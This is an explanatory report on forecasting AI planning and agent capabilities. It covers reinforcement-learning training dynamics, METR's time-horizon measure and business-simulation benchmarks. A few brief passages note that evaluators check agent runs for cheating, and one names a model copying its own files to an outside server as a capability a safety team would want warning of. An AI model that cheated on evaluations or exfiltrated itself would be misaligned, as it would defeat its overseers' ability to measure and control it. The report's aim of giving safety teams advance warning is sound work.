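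Forecasts are less reliable for planning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and a second on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued both runs to step 350 to check the forecasts. The forecasts held up well for mathematics but were less dependable for coding and for ACPBench, a set of questions about the component skills of planning. Neither run included planning problems, so the ACPBench forecasts also depended on how well training on other subjects transferred to planning.

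### Long plateaus followed by rapid rises

Training curves look very different when a model almost never succeeds at first. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built DELTA, a benchmark of programming puzzles, to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it can't already do.

One set of puzzles comes from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model writes the factory as a program in a language the researchers invented. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given series of colours. The answer is a program rather than a sequence of actions, so this isn't classical planning, but the model must still work out how its parts will behave together.

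Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training with all-or-nothing scores stalled, as the weights in GRPO would suggest. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a factory handled correctly. The partial scores rose for about 100 training steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of attempts fully correct.

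They then switched back to all-or-nothing scores. For about 450 steps, the model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%. The researchers call this "grokking", a term from earlier experiments in which small networks memorised arithmetic examples and, much later, suddenly began to solve new ones.

A success rate can rise a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, and still look flat on a graph. But steady growth probably can't explain the whole curve. If the odds of success had multiplied at a constant rate, going from 1% to 50% would have taken about as long as going from 0.01% to 1%, or a few hundred more steps. Sun and colleagues describe a faster leap, so progress seems to have sped up.

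In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) produced both plateaus and steady progress by changing only the mixture of training problems. They trained models to multiply two numbers of equal length and gave credit only if the whole answer was right. The table compares their runs with those from DELTA.

| Training problems | Model | Length of run | Result |
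|---|---|---|---|
| *Manufactoria*, HAS family | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | over 450 steps after warm-up | under 1% for about 450 steps, then nearly 100% |
| *Manufactoria*, harder PREPEND family | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | not stated | no full solutions, even with partial credit |
| Programs that simulate bouncing balls | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 300 steps | near zero, then a jump to about 70% around step 200 |
| 3-digit or 4-digit multiplication | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1,000 steps | above 90% within 100 steps |
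| 5-digit multiplication | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1,000 steps | zero throughout |
| Multiplication with every length from 3 to 9 digits | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1,000 steps | each length starts to improve soon after the one before |
| Multiplication with 3, 6 and 9 digits | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1,000 steps | long plateau at the middle length, zero at the longest |

When the training mixture included every length, it always contained problems just beyond the model's current ability. Learning to multiply 4-digit numbers let the model solve a few 5-digit problems, and it improved further by learning from those successes. When the mixture included only 3, 6 and 9 digits, success at one length helped little with the next. Qwen3-4B-Base showed the same contrast between a mixture of 4, 6 and 10 digits and one with wider gaps, of 4, 10 and 18 digits.

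The researchers derived this result for a simplified transformer that applies a given series of operations in order. For a problem with *n* steps and accuracy per step *p*, the reward is roughly *p*ⁿ, and the training signal is roughly proportional to

*p*ⁿ(1 − *p*)

On a 45-step problem, the signal is 100 times stronger at 90% accuracy than at 80%, and almost 600 times stronger at 95%.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that steady improvement in a model's accuracy per step, *p*, can look abrupt when it is measured by *p*ⁿ, the chance of getting all *n* steps right. In reinforcement learning with all-or-nothing rewards, *p*ⁿ also controls how fast the model learns, so *p* itself can stay nearly flat for a long time and then climb quickly. Switching to a different measure afterwards would not smooth out that curve.

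The theory still explains more about execution than about planning. The simplified model receives the operations in the right order and doesn't have to choose between them, and multiplication has a standard procedure. Huang, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet analyse planning and search.

The skills that easier problems teach also matter. Sun and colleagues tried to prepare a model for the HAS puzzles by training it on easier families. Puzzles about recognising colour patterns helped it master HAS, but puzzles that treat the colours as digits of a number did not, even though the two families had been about equally hard for models. A mixture with a smooth range of difficulty could therefore still produce plateaus if its easy problems teach the wrong skills.

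Large companies probably train on much broader mixtures than these experiments used. That should make the average curve smoother, but a model could still fail on a rare kind of problem in the mixture for most of a run and then improve on it quickly.

### Does the training create ability or make it more reliable?

Reinforcement learning might teach models new ways to solve problems, or it might only make them use their existing methods more often. One test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training only improves reliability, the original model should match the trained one given enough attempts.

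According to Sun and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models did as well or better with many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model limits what a model can learn to solve.

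In response, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied longer training in *ProRL*. They trained for about 2,100 steps, according to Khatri and colleagues, and found that longer training widened the range of problems a model could solve, especially on tasks where the original model did badly. Examples included puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions.

Cheng and colleagues later made the same comparison with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Their tests included a planning task (BoxNet), mathematics competition problems (AIME), and a broader mathematics test (MATH-500).

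| Test | Attempts | Qwen3-14B-Base | After training on mathematics | After training on mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet | 1 | 4% | 10% | 11% |
| | 1,024 | 34% | 51% | 67% |
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 16% | 33% | 44% |
| | 1,024 | 90% | 83% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| | 1,024 | 77% | 83% | 90% |
| MATH-500 | 1 | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| | 1,024 | 98% | 97% | 96% |

On all four tests, the model trained on mathematics scored about as well with one attempt as the original model did with four. On BoxNet, both models scored 9.9%. So when the number of attempts is small, much of the improvement looks like greater reliability.

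At 1,024 attempts, results differ between tests. Yue and colleagues' pattern appears on AIME 2024, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the drop from 90% to 83% amounts to two problems. AIME answers are also whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

BoxNet is the more informative test because a lucky guess is much less likely to produce a complete valid plan. The trained model solved 40% of BoxNet problems in 256 attempts, more than the original model solved in 1,024. This result favours Liu and colleagues' view, at least for tasks where the original model rarely succeeds.

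Still, the trained model may not have learned any new methods. Cheng and colleagues prove that training can raise pass@k just by making rare but useful methods more common. It can also lower pass@k by suppressing a method that some problems need. When they compared 16 answers per question from each model, the average number of distinct methods fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though the original model might have used it if given more attempts.

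The results on the HAS puzzles are ambiguous in the same way. No successes in 12,800 attempts suggests a success rate below about 0.02%, but the rate could still be above zero. There may be no clear distinction between creating an ability and amplifying one that extremely rarely appears.

But the distinction matters a lot for forecasting. If training mostly makes existing methods more reliable, developers can look for an ability in advance by giving the model many attempts. The model also has some successes to learn from at the start, so its progress is less likely to stall and then leap. And if the original model sets the limits, they should shift as gradually as pretraining improves that model. Pretraining may have thresholds, as Du and colleagues found, but reinforcement learning would add fewer surprises.

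If training can raise a success rate from below one in 5,000 to nearly 100%, sampling a model beforehand gives much less warning of the improvement. A model that failed every puzzle 128 times would look safe by any ordinary test. Partial scores might help, but on the HAS puzzles they were also a poor guide, because they levelled off before the success rate jumped.

Even if the reliability view is correct, planning ability can change quickly in practice. A plan that works once in 1,000 attempts is of little use when a mistake has consequences or nobody can check the result, but reinforcement learning can make the same plan dependable within one training run.

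### Small models that learn to find paths

Experiments with small models make it easier to see which part of planning is hard to learn. In the path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024, several paths lead out from a central point. The model gets the end point of one path and a shuffled list of all the connections, and must write the route from the centre to that end point.

Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, where the model has to trace the route backwards from the goal to choose the right path. After that, each point has only one connection leading outwards, so the model just has to follow it. Models that predict one token at a time struggle with the first choice, according to Google DeepMind's *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*.

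Suppose there are five paths of ten steps each, and only one leads to the goal. A model that guesses the first step and follows the path perfectly from there has an average accuracy of 92% per step, if each step is scored with the earlier ones filled in correctly, but it reaches the goal only 20% of the time. If it then learns to choose the first step correctly, its average accuracy rises by 8 percentage points and its success rate by 80. The formula *p*ⁿ gives a success rate of 43% before this improvement because it assumes every step is equally hard. In planning, one decision can matter much more than the rest, which an average over all the steps doesn't show.

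The DeepMind researchers point out that Blocksworld has a similar structure. The table corresponds to the centre and each stack to a path, so finding the stack containing a particular block is like choosing the right path. A reasoning model can trace the connections before committing to a first move, as in the Sussman anomaly.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies how a very small transformer could learn such tracing from rewards alone. The model gets a starting point on one of two separate chains of points and has to name the end of that chain. It gets a reward only for the right final answer. A transformer with one layer can do this by writing down the points along the way, but under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always do it in one step.

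The researchers prove that training succeeds if enough of the examples start near the end of a chain. The model first learns to follow a chain for a few steps, then applies the same rule to longer chains, including ones longer than any it trained on. Without enough of these short examples, its behaviour hardly changes even after an exponentially long time. This agrees with the multiplication experiments, although the task again involves following a path rather than choosing one.

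The reward in this task doesn't penalise detours, so a model could earn nearly the full reward by moving back and forth until it reached the right end. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that training still leads the model to take the direct route. They studied one small network on one task, and larger reasoning models often write plans that are longer than necessary.

Reinforcement learning may also give a model a more complete map of a puzzle. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes an experiment with all 73 possible arrangements of four blocks. A model first learned to imitate example paths between arrangements, but its weights represented only some of the links between neighbouring arrangements. Further training with either of two kinds of reinforcement learning improved this map, and one of them, Q-learning, made it almost complete. This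 is probably because the model generated its own paths during reinforcement learning, so it could find links missing from the examples.

These studies also suggest that a network can change internally before its behaviour does. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes research on grokking in which useful structures formed gradually inside a network while its accuracy stayed flat. In Huang, Wen and colleagues' theory, easy problems keep sharpening the model's attention after it has mastered them, which improves its performance on harder problems only later.

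Behaviour can therefore lag behind the internal change, but it doesn't always. In the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, new attention patterns and new abilities appeared together. Huang, Wen and colleagues also measured attention in a small network trained only on long problems, where attention and reward both levelled off at a low value. Their evidence for hidden progress in mixed training is mathematical, since the measurements they report for those runs are of reward.

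If the internal change comes first, developers could in principle detect an ability before it shows up in test scores, but they would need to know what to measure. In these small networks, the researchers knew which connections the model needed to learn because they had designed the task.

### Transfer to other puzzles and tasks

Training can raise a model's planning scores without providing much evidence of general planning ability. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) trained Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) to imitate example plans in Blocksworld and Logistics. The trained model averaged 99.2% on new problems of the same kind. The Blocksworld problems had three to five blocks, like those in *PlanBench*, where LLaMA 3.1 405B had scored 62.6% without such training. Training on a particular puzzle can thus enable a small model to outscore one about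 45 times its size on that puzzle.

Skills do transfer to closely related problems. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on basic versions of six kinds of bouncing-ball simulation. It then solved 70–85% of new basic problems, 50–75% of slightly harder ones and 15–50% of those at medium difficulty, but fewer than 10% of the hard ones. Training also raised its success rate on problems that combined two of the skills, such as a moving box with gravity, from almost zero to 60–70%. It still solved almost none of the problems that required a different kind of solution, such as finding a ball path that repeats perfectly.

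Transfer from one planning puzzle to another is harder to establish. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on four puzzle families, including Blocksworld and Spanner, with added safety rules. They used example plans first, then reinforcement learning with partial credit. They report that the models generalise across domains, meaning that one model can solve new problems in all four families. That is useful for a robot with several known jobs, but it doesn't show that practice with Blocksworld helps with a type of puzzle the model has never seen.

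The BoxNet results are better evidence of broad transfer, because the score rose from 4% to 10% after training on mathematics alone. But how this training affected other tasks depended heavily on the model. Cheng and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after mathematics | Gemma before | Gemma after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
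| ACPBench (planning skills) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

After training in mathematics, Qwen gained 12 percentage points on planning skills, while Gemma lost 4. Adding code to the training raised Qwen's score further, to 72.1%. Some of Qwen's gain may have come from learning to answer questions in the expected form, since its developers had not yet tuned this version to follow instructions. Qwen's score on CoQA, a reading comprehension test, rose from 12% to 54% after the same mathematics training, which is hard to explain by better reasoning alone.

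The two models' scores also changed in opposite directions on ToolUse, the test in the table that most resembles an AI agent's work. Qwen became better at questions about planning but worse at calling tools, while Gemma did the reverse.

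## How long a task AI agents can complete

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop, running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Qwen's lower ToolUse score suggests that a model good at planning puzzles isn't necessarily good at this. The longest continuous record of agents' progress is METR's 50% time horizon, which goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing.

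### How METR builds the measure

Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people anywhere from a few seconds to about 30 hours. A program scores each attempt as a success or failure.

To measure a task's length, METR pays experienced professionals to do it as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If three people finish a task in 60, 90 and 150 minutes and a fourth fails, its length is the cube root of 60 × 90 × 150, or about 93 minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

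The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *P* is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes people *t* minutes. A higher *α* means a more able agent, and a higher *β* means that its chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer. *P* is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*.

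Take an imaginary agent with *α* = 4.2 and *β* = 0.6. Its horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, and the curve predicts these success rates:

| Time people need | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 23% |
| 34 hours | 8% |

The same agent's 80% horizon is only about 26 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR originally put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

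The curve is only a convenient summary. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* applied METR's method to mathematics problems in 2026, and also fitted a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. It found that the two curves ranked the models in much the same way, and neither explains how a model solves a problem.

### From two seconds to sixteen hours

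The table gives METR's estimates for models that were at or near the frontier when they came out. The figures for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published by Faster, Please!

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
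|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
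| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | about 16 hours | outside the reliable range |

From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled almost fifteen times in a little over seven years, or about once every six months. The pace has not been constant. When METR released Time Horizon 1.1, it gave these doubling times, with 95% intervals where available:

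| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, using the original scores for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the difference between the columns comes from the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made progress between them look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

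The doubling time depends less on errors in the human completion times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR's strongest professionals tended to get the hardest tasks, those tasks would look too short, and correcting for that could change the doubling time.

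The newest estimates are the least certain. METR warns that Time Horizon 1.1 can't reliably measure above 16 hours, because the best models fail too few of its tasks. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered that to about 12 in March 2026 after correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting.

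METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse at tasks that call for judgement.

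### Is the growth smooth?

The whole series lies fairly close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear increase or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a fixed date.

The horizon grew slowly and then quickly. It rose from about 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 to 5 with GPT-4o fourteen months later, while doubling every seven months would have taken it to 14. Seven months after GPT-4o, o1 reached 40 minutes. Scores for OpenAI's models on plain Blocksworld followed the same pattern.

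The research group Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested whether reasoning models had broken the earlier trend. It used four measures of progress:

- METR's 50% time horizon
- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score
- an index of mathematics tests
- WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and can't use outside tools

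For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, checked how well they predicted the next six months, and repeated this with more and more of the data. On every measure except WeirdML V2, the best forecasts came from separate straight lines for ordinary models and reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 results best, with no sign of a break. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks as tightly restricted as WeirdML's. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

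Epoch AI's results are strong evidence that progress sped up and weaker evidence that it did so in one step. On each individual measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the data about as well as the two lines did. Companies also began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per answer within the same few months, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

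The faster growth may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 update, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. Its author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of computing spending. On this view, horizons grew unusually fast because spending on reinforcement learning could grow quickly from a very small base. That would be compatible with DeepMind's approximate continuity.

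### A step in 2026?

Two models released in 2026 may mark jumps. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. But the interval around Opus 4.6's estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration is real or a statistical artefact.

Mythos Preview is a more interesting case because its 80% horizon falls well inside the range METR can measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at about 4 hours. In February, METR put Opus 4.6's at 1 hour 3 minutes. Almost two doublings in three months would be far ahead of the trend.

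That comparison is questionable, though, because METR fits a separate slope *β* for each model, and the 80% horizon depends heavily on it. Opus 4.5, for instance, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Nguyen and Fithian found that giving every model the same slope predicted new results better on 11 of 12 scores. Much of the variation in slope is therefore probably noise, and part of the leap in 80% horizons may be too.

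The shape of the trend also depends on whether unreleased models are included. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could support a case for a single step at Mythos, with no other change in pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models turns the step into a steeper slope. The internal scores come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express quotes this estimate in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The index covers many abilities besides planning.

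METR attributes most of this acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question.

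### Averages can hide sudden changes on single tasks

METR's curve averages over many tasks, so it can be much smoother than the results on individual tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of combinations of model and task, all the runs had the same result. If runs were independent and succeeded with the probability given by a METR-style curve, that would happen in only about 60% of combinations.

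A given model, then, reliably completes or reliably fails most tasks. As the horizon grows, tasks move from the failures to the successes, and the smooth curve mainly tracks how many have moved. An individual task might switch from certain failure to certain success between two releases. Averaging similarly smoothed out the leaps in Baherwani and colleagues' training runs.

Even when the overall horizon grows smoothly, a safety team can use it to estimate only roughly when a model will acquire a particular ability, such as copying its own files to an outside server.

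### How steady growth passes a threshold within months

Steady growth can be enough to take the best model past an important threshold, such as an eight-hour working day, in a single release. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. At one doubling every 131 days, the horizon would pass eight hours in about two and a half months. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours.

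Agents take longer to become reliable. With *β* = 0.6, as in the imaginary agent above, raising success on eight-hour tasks from 10% to 90% takes a little over seven doublings, or about two years and seven months at 131 days each. Someone who can use an agent that succeeds half the time will therefore have a useful one long before someone who needs it to succeed nine times in ten. A person with harmful aims who can tolerate several failures may be closer to the first case.

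Forecasts are also sensitive to the doubling time. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon, a year of growth would bring it to 19 hours if the doubling time is 196 days, 37 hours if it is 131 days, and 92 hours if it is 89 days. All three doubling times come from METR's data.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By 5 March, she had called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By May, the estimated horizon for Mythos Preview had passed her 20th percentile.

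Steady growth gives useful warning only if people can measure how long a task current models can complete. If a developer needs six months to prepare safeguards for models with a 40-hour horizon, and the doubling time is 131 days, it has to begin when the horizon is about 15 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans sixteen months of progress at that rate, so the developer might start preparing nearly a year late even if it read every result correctly.

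### Does human time measure difficulty?

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with results from 26 models. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a curve that could bend to fit the data but was the same for every model. To check it, they held back groups of related tasks and predicted how models would do on them. Their predictions did better on all 12 scores than those from the single-slope version of METR's method.

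The curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 or 3 minutes, so extending the length of task AI can complete from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

The flat stretch could produce a mirage of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues described. A slight improvement in ability could raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, which would look like a sudden leap on a graph of horizons. The rise in horizon from GPT-4o to o1 crosses this range.

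But the flat stretch probably doesn't explain that surge. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled the results, the graph was almost identical to METR's. METR fits a straight line, which smooths over the flat stretch, so its plot follows ability more closely than task length. The pause after GPT-4 and the rise that followed therefore appear in ability too. The numbers in minutes for models of that period are less reliable, and for some of those models, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's intervals.

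Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond about 30 hours. Another flat stretch there could make horizons jump from days to weeks with little change in ability, while a steep stretch could make progress appear to stall.

Lewis makes a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Benchmark scores can usually rank models correctly, but they don't have equal units, so a ten-point gain at the bottom of a scale may be much larger or smaller than one at the top. Without equal units, claims that progress is accelerating or slowing down have no clear meaning.

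Measuring tasks in human time partly addresses this objection, because an hour is always twice as long as half an hour. But equal ratios of time need not be equal steps in difficulty, and the flat stretch shows that they aren't. Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast is therefore open to Lewis's criticism, since stretching or squeezing the scale would change that ratio.

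Some conclusions, such as whether a model has passed an eight-hour horizon, depend only on the order of time horizons. Warning time depends more on when models pass a given level than on whether the trend leading up to it is a straight line.

### Are the tasks too tidy?

Witkin, one of the critics whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic. METR's own ratings partly support him. METR scores tasks on sixteen kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. The tasks have a clearer scope than real work, need less outside context and are scored automatically.

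METR accepts much of this. It describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. In METR's view, an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work.

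METR responds that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, though from very different levels. If tidy tasks inflated every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same. Naam argues, however, that the gap between tidy and messy work is widening, and calculates that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI and Google is only minutes.

In some kinds of work, the time a task takes people may be the wrong measure of how hard it is for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long tasks that involve operating a computer's graphical programs. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that take people less than half an hour. The shorter tasks were hard because agents have trouble reading the screen and using the controls, which better planning would not fix.

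### How much of the time horizon is planning?

To complete a long software task, an agent has to know the tools, work out an approach, carry it out accurately and notice when something goes wrong. It may fail despite a good plan because it doesn't know how an obscure library behaves, or succeed with almost no planning because it saw a similar project in training.

A model's successes therefore give a rough lower limit on its planning ability, since it must have planned as well as those tasks required, but its failures don't give an upper limit. The lower limit is also loose, because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many decisions it needs. METR notes that agents take fewer actions than people, partly because they can often write a program in a single action and have less to look up. A task that takes a person two hours might need only a few decisions from a model.

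METR excludes tasks that are long only because they repeat. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. This differs from classical planning, because the agent can't know in advance what its actions will reveal. It can choose each action after seeing the result of the last, so it might complete a day's work without thinking more than a few steps ahead.

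*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that the horizon also depends on how well an agent recovers from its own mistakes. An agent that gets better at this can therefore complete longer tasks without planning any better. Attempts to correct mistakes don't always help, since some models change correct answers to wrong ones when prompted to reconsider.

To separate planning from an agent's other abilities, researchers could give the agent a skilled person's plan for each task, much as Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan for their running sums, and measure how much this lengthens the tasks it can complete. If the gain were small, better planning alone would not help agents complete much longer tasks.

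Time horizons and Blocksworld scores rose sharply at the same time, as we would expect if weak planning had been limiting agents. But reasoning models also became much better at execution, which alone could have lengthened time horizons.

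## Simulated businesses, unfamiliar games and real work

A Blocksworld puzzle gives the model the starting state, the goal and the effect of every action before its first move. Office work is rarely so clearly defined. Lee points out that one task often depends on others, that it may be unclear what needs doing, and that people can disagree about whether the result is good. Several newer tests include some of these difficulties.

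| Test | Actions | State | Effects | Feedback | Goal | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | given | visible | certain and known | immediate | fixed | none |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games without instructions) | controls given, use to be discovered | mostly visible | certain but unknown | immediate for moves, rare for goals | to be discovered | none, or simple moving figures |
| KellyBench (football betting) | given | partly hidden | uncertain | after each matchday | fixed | a betting market that doesn't react |
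| Vending-Bench 2 (vending machine) | given, but suppliers to be found | partly hidden | uncertain | often days later | fixed | suppliers and customers |
| CEO-Bench (software company) | given, but some customer groups to be found | mostly hidden | uncertain | days to weeks later | fixed | customers and a competitor that reacts |
| METR's evaluation-design task | open | partly hidden | uncertain | only when staff judge the result | to be interpreted | none |
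| Research tasks at OpenAI | open | partly hidden | uncertain | minutes to days later | often to be interpreted | researchers who can step in |

The business and betting simulations have goals as simple as Blocksworld's, since the score is the money left at the end. They are hard because the agent has to learn how its world works while already spending money. METR's time-horizon tasks are closer to Blocksworld than to these simulations. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work, which includes that they involve no other agents and that few of them penalize mistakes.

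### A year with a vending machine

The longest series of scores comes from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, bargains with them by email and moves stock from storage to the machine. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to substitute different goods, deliveries can arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

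A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The table shows models from three companies on the September 2026 leaderboard, in order of release within each company.

| Company | Model | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 ± $1,367 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
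| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 ± $1,346 |
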